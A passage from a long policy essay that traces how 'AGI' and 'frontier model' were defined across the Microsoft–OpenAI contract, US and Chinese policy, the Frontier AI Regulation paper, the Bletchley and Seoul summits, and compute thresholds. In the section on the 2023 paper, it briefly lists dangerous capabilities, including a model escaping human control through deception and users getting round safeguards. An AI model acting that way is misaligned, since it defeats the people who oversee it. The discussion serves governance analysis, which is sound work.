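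The arrangement needed a board independent of Microsoft, and that independence came into doubt in November 2023. After the board fired Altman, he and Microsoft's executives exchanged messages about who should sit on a new one. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objected to two candidates and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined. Nadella testified in 2026 that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them, GeekWire reported. Even so, Microsoft had helped choose the people who could declare AGI, and it had the most to lose from that declaration.

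### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under the reported agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion according to the passage Willison quotes.

The figure follows from the profit caps. A January 2026 court order in *Musk v. Altman* (FindLaw, 2026) lists Microsoft's caps as $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on the 2021 one and $60 billion on the 2023 one. These total $92 billion, the return Microsoft's president had projected to its board in January 2023. The remaining $8 billion or so presumably belonged to other early investors.

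The test's logic was that investors should get their full return before losing access to the technology. It had little to do with intelligence. Paul Thurrott, who writes about Microsoft, argued in *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* that the companies could have tied the deal to profits and left AGI out of it. He also thought the clause favoured Microsoft, since OpenAI had never made a profit. The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

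Microsoft's $60 billion cap was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, reaching about $124 billion by 2028. If the AGI test moved with the caps, the contract's threshold for AGI would have risen every January, regardless of what the software could do.

The profit test was more precise than the Charter's wording but would not necessarily have settled a dispute. Accountants can add up actual profits, but according to The Information's report, the systems only needed "the ability to generate" the profits, which calls for a forecast. OpenAI could have argued that a new model would obviously earn $100 billion over time, and Microsoft could have replied that competitors would drive the price down.

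The profit test was also much less relevant to safety, because profits depend on prices, costs and rivals. A dangerous system that sold badly could fail it for years. The Decoder reported that a system also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. This version reflects slightly better on the companies, but the added requirement made the test harder to pass and so kept AGI within Microsoft's licence for longer. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that is right, the companies had given up much of the original protection by 2023.

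### The dispute of 2025

An early declaration of AGI would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. Microsoft was reportedly entitled to about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which exceeded $20 billion in 2025, so the payments were worth roughly $4 billion a year. A declaration also threatened Microsoft's access to later models, and Microsoft had built its own products on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI had reasons to hesitate too, because it depended on Microsoft for computing and would have had to defend the declaration in public and perhaps in court.

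According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, by mid-2025 OpenAI's executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. In February Nadella had publicly dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as nonsensical, and in August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder.

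Wired reported in June 2025 that an unpublished OpenAI research paper, which sorted AI systems into five levels of general capability, had become an issue in the negotiations over concern that it could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. The concern makes sense if the paper resembled the five-level scale of July 2024. OpenAI had not yet reached level two on that scale, and The Decoder matched the Charter's definition of AGI to level five, so OpenAI would have struggled to announce AGI a year after publishing such a scale.

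The episode suggests that AGI is a poor contract term. A graded scale of abilities helps people outside OpenAI judge how fast AI is advancing, but the company had a financial reason to keep such a scale vague or unpublished. Microsoft would have gained commercially from a strict one.

OpenAI could pressure Microsoft by threatening to declare AGI, and Microsoft could block OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. Microsoft had an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure because it had contributed 85% of the investors' money. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* (2025) put OpenAI's potential loss at up to $10 billion if the conversion did not happen by the end of the year. On September 11, the companies signed a non-binding memorandum, which Microsoft (2025) announced in a few sentences that did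 not mention AGI.

### The expert panel

The final agreement followed on October 28, 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an "independent expert panel" would now verify any declaration of AGI that it made. Verification would end the revenue share. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and now included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

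That last change mattered most for safety, although the panel got more attention. The original clause was supposed to keep AGI out of Microsoft's commercial licence. From October 2025, Microsoft could have access to AGI for up to seven years, whatever the panel decided. An AGI declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, but letting others sell the technology too would have done little to make it safer.

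Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay below set amounts of computing, which were well above what the leading models of the day had used. This limit was easier to check than anything in the companies' definitions of AGI, because engineers can measure computing.

Using an outside panel was a sensible way to fix one real weakness in the old arrangement. The technology writer M. G. Siegler called the board's role "a huge conflict of interest", which is a little harsh on the 2019 design, since it included a rule about directors' financial stakes. But the October restructuring made the conflict worse. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion, so its board's ruling on AGI would have affected the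 value of the Foundation's own shares.

*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025) described the panel's role on the day of the announcement, but the companies had not named its members. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use. The OpenAI Charter's definition requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, including physical work. Fortune (2025) gave the Charter's definition as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. That is a noticeably lower bar, and an expert who used it could verify AGI years earlier.

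The panel also had no announced power to act unless OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI had built an extraordinarily capable system but not declared it AGI, the experts would have had nothing to verify.

### One system, three answers

A hypothetical system shows how much the tests differed. Suppose OpenAI builds a program that works unattended for weeks and outperforms nearly all scientists and engineers, who together earn 10% of all wages. At other jobs it is no better than an average employee. It is expensive to run and has few customers, so it makes only $5 billion in profit a year.

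| Test | What counts | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| The Charter's wording | It outperforms people at 10% of paid work | No |
| $100 billion in profit | It earns $5 billion a year | In 20 years, at this rate |
| Expert panel | Whatever definition the experts use | Yes, if they want world-class mastery of many fields |

If a rival releases a similar program for free and the profit falls to $1 billion a year, the wait under the profit test grows from 20 years to 100, even though the program is just as capable. OpenAI could also argue that the program already qualifies as AGI because it has the ability to earn $100 billion, perhaps by inventing new drugs. The panel would decide that it doesn't qualify if its members preferred the Charter's definition.

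The program's skill at AI research matters more for safety than any of this. The program would have stayed in Microsoft's licence under the profit test, or if a board had followed the Charter's wording. A panel might have recognised it as AGI, but by the time the companies created the panel, a finding of AGI no longer cut off Microsoft's access to a model.

### How the clause ended

The October terms lasted six months. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement saying that their own deal still stood and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). They had not published the definition, so readers could not check this claim. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses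 the company, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and Microsoft made "some noises" about disputing the deal but did not sue.

Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced another revision. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total limit. The Information later reported that limit as $38 billion. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider.

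The announcement did not mention AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft reached the same conclusion. They are almost certainly right about the payments, since payments that don't depend on technology progress can't stop because AGI arrives.

After the change, Microsoft no longer had to fear that a panel of unknown experts would cut off billions of dollars a year, and OpenAI got a cap on what it owed and the freedom to work with Amazon. OpenAI described the benefits as certainty and "greater predictability".

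For the revenue share, I think a date is better drafting than an AGI trigger, and nothing of value was lost in the change. Everyone will agree when 2030 has arrived, so no panel is needed. Neither company has a financial reason to distort a scientific judgement any more, and OpenAI is freer to publish its own estimates of how capable its systems are. The 20% of sales that OpenAI owes Microsoft was never a safety question, and tying it to AGI mostly gave both companies a reason to argue about the word.

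A fixed end date is harder to justify for the licence, because it stays the same whatever OpenAI builds. If in 2027 OpenAI developed a system too dangerous for any company to sell, Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 unless some other term applied. Brockman's option of refusing a licence or the "appropriate safety guardrails" of October 2025 might have been such a term, but the April announcement mentions neither. The companies could have used a date for the payments and a separate safety condition for the technology, such as tests for specific dangerous abilities, run by an outside body. That would have kept the purpose of the 2019 clause without requiring anybody to define AGI. Still, the April revision itself did little to reduce safety, because the companies had given up the exclusion of AGI the previous October.

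OpenAI's mission still depends on AGI, but its current governance page, *Our structure*, no longer says that the board determines when the company has reached it. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, have set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when they get there.

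## AGI as a national goal: the United States and China

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made pursuing AGI the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, comparing the task to the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

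### The commission's definition

According to the commission, people generally define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". The commission says in the same sentence that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher standard. A system that did all mental work about as well as a typical professional would arguably meet the first standard but not the second, because the best lawyers and historians would still outperform it.

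The second bar describes superintelligence. It is even stricter than Bostrom's 1998 definition, under which people could still be ahead in a few fields. It also differs from how most people used the term AGI in 2024. OpenAI's Charter and Google DeepMind's scale both defined AGI to include weaker systems.

The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority label, which obliges firms to fill those orders first. But it proposed no test for whether AGI had been acquired, and no one to apply such a test. The Manhattan Project's physicists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded in the desert, but officials running an AGI programme would have had to choose between two criteria for success that could be met years apart.

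Within about a week, the press had described the goal in two more ways. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, a Reuters report (Martina and Tong, 2024), described systems as smart as humans or smarter. The Washington Times (2024) described capabilities "that surpass anything China has created". The commission had found that the United States already led the world in AI models, so the country had roughly met the Washington Times version of the goal before the programme began.

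The commission gave little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Its key findings on Chinese AI cover chips, cloud computing, models and data, but do not mention AGI. Commissioners argued mainly that being first brings advantages. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone was heading towards AGI. Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, an argument that would apply equally to other major technologies.

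### AGI in US defence law

A year later, Congress enacted something much smaller. On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced S. 2604 (2025), a bill for an AGI Steering Committee at the Pentagon. It defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems for specific tasks. This bar is far lower than the commission's, and the word "potential" lowers it further. Supporters of almost any strong model could argue that, with better tools, it had the potential to match people at most mental tasks.

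The provision creating the committee became law on December 18, 2025, in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, one of the annual acts that set US defence policy. By then lawmakers had renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and dropped an earlier version's definition of artificial general intelligence, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The final text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), defines "innovation ecosystem" but not "artificial general intelligence", which it uses four times.

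The act dropped the definition and gave the committee more cautious duties. Under Rounds's bill, the committee would have developed a strategy for adopting AGI, with ethical guardrails and ideas for financing it, such as loans and purchase commitments. Under the act, it must develop a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI, and for reducing their risks. It must also consider how people can override AI and how commanders can keep oversight of it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counts the section among its policy wins.

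Leaving AGI undefined does little harm to most of the committee's work. No payment or penalty depends on the word, and the committee's main duty covers any system more advanced than existing ones, whatever it is called. The missing definition matters more for its duty to assess "any pursuit" of AGI by America's adversaries, because the committee has to decide what would count as pursuing it.

The committee consists mostly of senior Pentagon officials. It must meet at least every three months, send Congress a report by January 31, 2027, with a public version, and close at the end of that year. It was due to be set up by April 1, 2026, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30 that it existed, though the Pentagon did not have to announce it. The act provides no dedicated staff or budget, and they warn that the committee might meet only three or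 four times before its report is due. Outsiders may also find it harder to see who is responsible, because the Pentagon's AI office, whose head sits on the committee, became the Super Intelligence Office after a presidential renaming order, and its website now lists only two officials, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

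In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan proposed adding a definition of AGI to the next defence act. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) defines AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". These include biological and nuclear applications, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. For safety, this is the most useful of the American definitions because it names dangerous abilities that evaluators can test one at a time. Harrigan also wanted the Pentagon to define "tiers" of AGI, which would avoid relying on a single threshold, and to study whether it should run a centralised, highly secure project to build AGI. The study would have revived the commission's idea without committing the Pentagon to it.

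### One Chinese term, two English ones

The American act also mentions "general purpose artificial intelligence", apparently meaning something broader than AGI. A Chinese translator could easily use *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) for both, since *tongyong* means general or all-purpose. Heide explains in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators render the phrase as AGI, "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. The last of these can describe the models behind today's chatbots.

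The term reached the top of Chinese politics in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. After a meeting on the economy, the Politburo, the 24 senior officials who lead the Communist Party, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, creating a good environment for innovation and preventing risks. Heide describes this as a first for a Politburo readout and translates the term as "general artificial intelligence". Jiang and Feng used "AGI" in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, as did the newsletter ChinaTalk under the headline *Xi Talks AGI*.

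The state-run Economic Daily defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", without mentioning matching or beating people. This definition is close to what Goertzel's circle had hoped to build. The chatbots of 2023 had some of these qualities but little autonomy.

In the weeks after the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government issued two plans with the term in their titles, and their contents fit both translations. Most of the measures Heide describes would help companies build ChatGPT-style large models. The city wanted to subsidise and pool computing power through a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre, and to gather more training data. But it also wanted research on alternative routes to general AI and on "intent alignment" (getting AI systems to do what people mean), a central concern of AI safety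 researchers.

The current five-year plan, from March 2026, gives the subject less than a sentence. After encouraging several kinds of AI research, it adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Here is the whole sentence translated both ways:

| Translation of the term | The sentence in English |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Encourage innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, and explore ways to develop general-purpose AI. |
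| AGI | Encourage innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, and explore the path to AGI. |

In the first version, China wants to improve a kind of technology it already has. In the second, China has officially set out to build a machine with human-level abilities, and agents and robots are steps towards it. The title of one forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, follows the second reading. One commenter preferred "general-purpose" and pointed out that even the English words "artificial general intelligence" don't imply beating humans at everything.

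### What officials seem to mean

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that officials do mean AGI. It cites local AGI projects from 2020 onwards and Shanghai's classification of AGI subfields by April 2025. But these are evidence only if *tongyong rengong zhineng* means AGI in the local documents, which is the point in dispute. The article also quotes Party leader Xi Jinping urging the Politburo that April to seize the opportunity and win the advantage, but he was talking about AI in general.

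The five-year plan's verb, "explore", is better evidence because it suggests something China does not have yet. By 2026 Chinese companies had been selling general-purpose models for years, so a plan to "explore" ways to develop them would be oddly tentative. But planners can also explore better ways to develop an existing industry, so the verb isn't conclusive.

The opposing evidence is mostly about priorities. In Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the official account of the April 2025 session, Xi told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications". Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that the account didn't mention general-purpose AI, AGI or superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues that China is racing to spread AI through its economy. A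 government could do that and still want AGI, so this evidence shows that AGI was not the main goal, but it doesn't show what officials mean by the term.

Chinese officials probably mean broadly capable systems, starting with large models, but haven't settled what counts as "general". American lawmakers haven't either, as the deleted definition shows. The difference matters to foreign readers because a plan to spread better chatbots calls for a different response than a plan to build a machine smarter than any human.

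### Did the words feed the race?

Translation could have made China look more like a rival in a race to AGI than it was. English versions that said "AGI" appeared in spring 2023, well before the commission's call to race. But the commission's key findings do not cite a Chinese AGI goal, so mistranslation probably had little effect on its recommendation. The loose use of AGI in English probably mattered more. The commission defined AGI, a term for roughly human-level AI, as something superhuman and recommended that Congress try to reach it first.

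The order of events also suggests that belief in a race outpaced the evidence. In March 2026, 16 months after the commission's recommendation, Senator Jim Banks sent the Pentagon questions for its new steering committee. He asked how China thinks about the opportunities and risks of "so-called" AGI or superintelligence (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The question was a good one, but it would have been more useful before anyone proposed a Manhattan Project.

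There is strong evidence that the rivalry would exist under any name. American-led limits on China's access to advanced computing were already in place when the Politburo first promoted *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The commission found the two countries "neck-and-neck" overall, with the lead depending on the technology. It put China clearly ahead in advanced batteries, where the term AGI plays no part. The 2026 defence act also restricts Pentagon use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose success in 2025 had surprised American officials.

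A race in AI can put pressure on safety even if no one calls it a race to AGI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy containing the line "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues quote it as a sign of how the department will weigh speed against security.

The word AGI suggests that the rivalry can be won, whereas countries can compete over batteries indefinitely, with the lead changing from year to year. Whether it can be won depends on a question in Banks's letter, which is whether AI could become so good at AI research that one side gains a lasting lead. If it could, being first matters as much as the commission thought, although a definition of AGI that covers every human task would be a poor guide to when this happens. If the gains come mainly from using AI throughout the economy,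 a country that gets there second could still catch up.

Banks calls this process "recursive improvement", and it is much the same as Good's intelligence explosion. Banks wants to know whether it could give one country a lasting advantage, while Good came to fear that competition between countries would let it lead to human extinction. According to Heide, Xi has called for "a raised level of AI safety governance". American and Chinese officials could discuss the process without first agreeing on how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

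## Frontier AI: a policy paper, an industry body and a summit

In November 2023, China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in a declaration on AI safety. It focused on "frontier" AI and didn't mention AGI. "Frontier" was such a new term that in July Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* had cautioned that it might not be widely accepted yet.

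AI researchers may have used the word "frontier" loosely for years. An early definition dates from May 2023, when Toby Shevlane and colleagues wrote about testing models for extreme risks. They defined frontier models as those that come close to or exceed the average abilities of the most capable existing models, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A near copy of an existing model would not count, presumably because testers would learn little from it.

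### The 2023 paper

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess" abilities dangerous enough to put the public at severe risk. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. Its examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

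"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities, because safety testing has to start before anyone knows what a model can do. Someone therefore has to judge a model that may not exist yet, and the paper admitted there was no rigorous way to do it. As a stand-in, it suggested counting the computing used in training, perhaps with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which would have cost roughly $100 million. According to the paper, no broadly capable model had yet shown dangerous enough abilities. On a strict reading, the category was probably empty at the time, although the paper recommended that regulators assume the next generation might belong in it.

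The paper named three problems for regulators:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Developers can predict how average performance improves with more computing, but not when a particular skill will appear. Users also find new skills after release. For example, simply asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems.
- **Deployment safety.** Users find ways around safeguards, and the same skill can be harmless or harmful. A model that writes good advertising copy can also write good propaganda.
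- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a copy is far cheaper. In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for particular users, such as police forces or power stations, would miss much of the danger, so regulators would have to look at development too. This is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on a model being the best in the world. A model that can help an amateur make a nerve agent raises all three problems even if ten others are better. "Frontier" was therefore an odd name for what the paper defined, and some co-authors preferred a definition based on advancing the frontier of abilities.

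The paper had 24 authors. Eight listed an affiliation with an AI developer: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research arm. A ninth had worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two worked at a law firm. According to a note, being listed as an author didn't mean endorsing every claim. The paper argued that self-regulation would probably be insufficient, and its options included government licences for developers.

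### The companies and the British government

On July 26, 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safe AI development (Anthropic, 2023). Their announcement, reposted as *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, no longer mentioned danger in the definition of frontier models. It defined them as large models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

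Taken literally, this definition excludes every released model, because a model can't exceed all existing models once it is one of them. The Forum later adopted a more workable rule for membership. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a frontier model must outperform all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum made this rule broad so that more companies could contribute.

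Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the Forum as possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum says it does not lobby, though it has the American tax status used by trade associations.

The British government adopted the word "frontier" that September. In April it had promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to spend on AI infrastructure and public services, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. On September 7 the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a statement to Parliament, explained that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, argued in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that a neutral party had to develop the tests for risk, or companies would be "marking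 their own homework". When he arrived in June, the department had one researcher with experience of frontier AI.

The definition changed within three weeks of the new name. On the day of the renaming, UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported a definition based on danger, close to the wording of the July paper. By September 26, the government's introduction to the coming *AI Safety Summit* described versatile general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This wording is so close to the Forum's that officials probably started from it. They added "match or", so the definition also covered existing models.

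The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published in October, used the term for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. It left out powerful but specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The countries at the summit widened the definition of frontier AI again. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers both general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, if they match or exceed the most advanced models of the time.

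The difference matters for a drug-discovery program that Anderljung and colleagues describe. When researchers told it to look for poisons, it proposed more than 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. The July paper excluded such programs on the grounds that their makers usually intend or foresee the harm, and that more targeted rules would suit them better. The Bletchley wording could include this program, but it's unclear which advanced models the program would have to match, since a chatbot and a molecule generator do different things. The declaration created no legal duties, so nobody needed to settle this.

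Companies committed to more at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 firms, including Samsung and China's Zhipu, that promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The firms also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

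This is a serious promise, and the text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and judges its own models. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, those that match or exceed the most advanced, so a signatory with weaker models could argue that it had nothing to report.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 20 signatories to the commitments by December 2025 and 12 companies with published policies. Ten of the 16 original signatories were among those 12. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were not. An outsider can't easily tell whether these six broke a promise or had no frontier model that needed a policy, because the commitments don't name anyone to decide.

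The frameworks brought danger back into the definition through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. METR found that every policy it studied in 2024 relied on them. Companies use "frontier" to identify which models to examine and the thresholds to decide what to do about them, which works better than using one word for both purposes.

### Is GPT-4 a frontier model?

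GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was still among the strongest models available that October, but whether it was a frontier model depends on the definition.

| Definition | GPT-4 in October 2023 | GPT-4 in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues: could have severely dangerous abilities | Probably not | Probably not |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023: exceeds the most advanced existing models | No, it was one of them | No |
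| UK government and Seoul: matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Yes | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, for membership: outperforms all others widely deployed for a year | Yes | No |
| Everyday use: made by a "frontier AI company" | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows a looser use of "frontier". In its discussion paper, the British government called OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic "frontier AI companies". Here the word describes a group of firms, regardless of what any one of their models can do.

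GPT-4 stopped being a frontier model because other models improved. Under the Forum's membership rule, a better model counted against it only after being widely available for a year. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4o in May 2024, so GPT-4 had lost that status by May 2025 at the latest.

A relative definition of frontier AI lets anyone classify a model by comparing benchmark scores, without first proving that it is dangerous, and the category keeps up with the technology. But a dangerous model is still dangerous after a better one comes out. Suppose a company releases a model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Two years later it is far behind the leaders and no longer counts as a frontier model, but it can still give that guidance, and by then it may be free to download. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, warns of this regulatory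 gap.

The models covered by a definition based on danger can change too. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, for example, that a model could drop out of their category if society's defences improved. That kind of change is easier to justify because the model has become less of a threat.

### Why "frontier" travelled further than AGI

The term "frontier" let governments discuss the most capable AI without taking a view on human-level machines. A minister who thought AGI was science fiction could still accept that some models were ahead of others. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, AGI carries cultural baggage and can seem speculative, which may delay regulation. "Frontier" also avoids the problem Microsoft and OpenAI had with declaring when AGI has arrived, because there is always a most advanced model.

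Neutrality can't be the whole explanation, because "general-purpose AI" also makes no claim about human-level minds, and European lawmakers were already using it. Anderljung and colleagues avoided that term partly to prevent confusion with the European law. But "frontier" is also a compliment, which "general-purpose" is not. Under the July paper's definition, a company that said it made frontier models was admitting that its product might help someone build a weapon, while under the Forum's definition it was saying that its product was among the best in the world. I suspect the compliment did a lot to make the word popular with the companies it described.

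Companies kept using the older term, AGI. In the UK government's press release on the Seoul commitments, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, talked about the promise of AGI, although the document he had just signed was entirely about frontier AI.

### Objections to the word

Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued in a 2024 paper that people should stop using the term "frontier AI". She objected to its colonial imagery and argued that it draws attention away from present harms and gives companies power to define what governments regulate.

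The colonial objection to "frontier" is that the word suggests empty land waiting for settlers, when people already lived there. The parallel is closest for training data, since developers have built models from the work of writers and artists who never agreed to its use. But it is hard to show that the image changed any policy. Some readers thought of space travel instead, as in *Captain's Log, Stardate 2023* (2023), a note on the British discussion paper from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

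Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that others shared the worry about present harms before the Bletchley summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, accepted "frontier AI" as convenient shorthand but warned that a definition based on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing system. That is true of the July paper's definition but less true of the one the government adopted, which covered ChatGPT but would still have excluded a biased system for screening job applicants.

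The Centre for Future Generations replied that focusing on frontier AI was understandable and need not mean neglecting other systems. However, one of its examples of dangerous AI was a self-driving car, which is not frontier AI by the British definition. The reply is reasonable for a two-day meeting, especially as British regulators were working separately on AI in medical devices and nuclear power, but it would be a poor defence of a whole national policy. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on an effective altruism forum, similarly calls the term very helpful for the most advanced current models but warns against governing only those.

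Helfrich's point about companies defining their own regulation has the most evidence. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, by the law firm Bristows, traced much of the summit's focus to the July paper. A third of that paper's authors had ties to AI developers, and the government's final wording closely resembles the Forum's. The best counterargument is that the July paper asked for outside enforcement and warned that industry might capture the regulators. But licences can also protect established companies from new competitors, a risk the paper acknowledged.

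The government's wording added "match or", so it covered products already on sale and brought more models into the discussion than the July paper's definition would have. Companies still gained a label that didn't accuse them of anything. At Seoul they also gained the right to set their own limits, so a company can keep its promise there by choosing a threshold that its models are far from reaching.

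## Frontier model as a legal threshold

Under the laws of California and New York, a frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The Bletchley and Seoul definitions instead compared a model with its rivals, which was adequate for documents that created no legal duties. But a company facing fines needs to know whether a law covers its model, ideally before spending $100 million on it, and it can't predict how capable its rivals' models will be.

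### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is the total number of operations, such as multiplications, that computers perform while training a model. A developer can work it out from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. If 10,000 chips each do 10^15 useful operations a second, they reach 10^26 operations after ten million seconds, or about 116 days.

Developers have to plan how much compute a training run will use, so they know the approximate total before it starts. Nobody can reliably predict when a particular dangerous ability will appear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for compute thresholds on these grounds, since they can trigger an audit or a risk assessment before training begins. The burden on industry would also be small, because only a few companies can afford the largest runs, and they do them once or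 twice a year.

Counting the operations used in training gives a rough indication of a model's ability because models trained with more compute generally score better on tests. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, calls compute a "useful proxy" for this reason in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

Lawmakers still have to decide where to set the threshold. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025), a threshold above the level of today's best models would apply only to models with new abilities that are hard to predict. A threshold at that level may already allow dangerous models. A lower one is the most cautious choice but may create unnecessary work. The paper gave 10^26 training operations as an example of a threshold above the frontier, but Elon Musk's company xAI had released a model past it a month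 earlier.

### The 2023 order and California's vetoed bill

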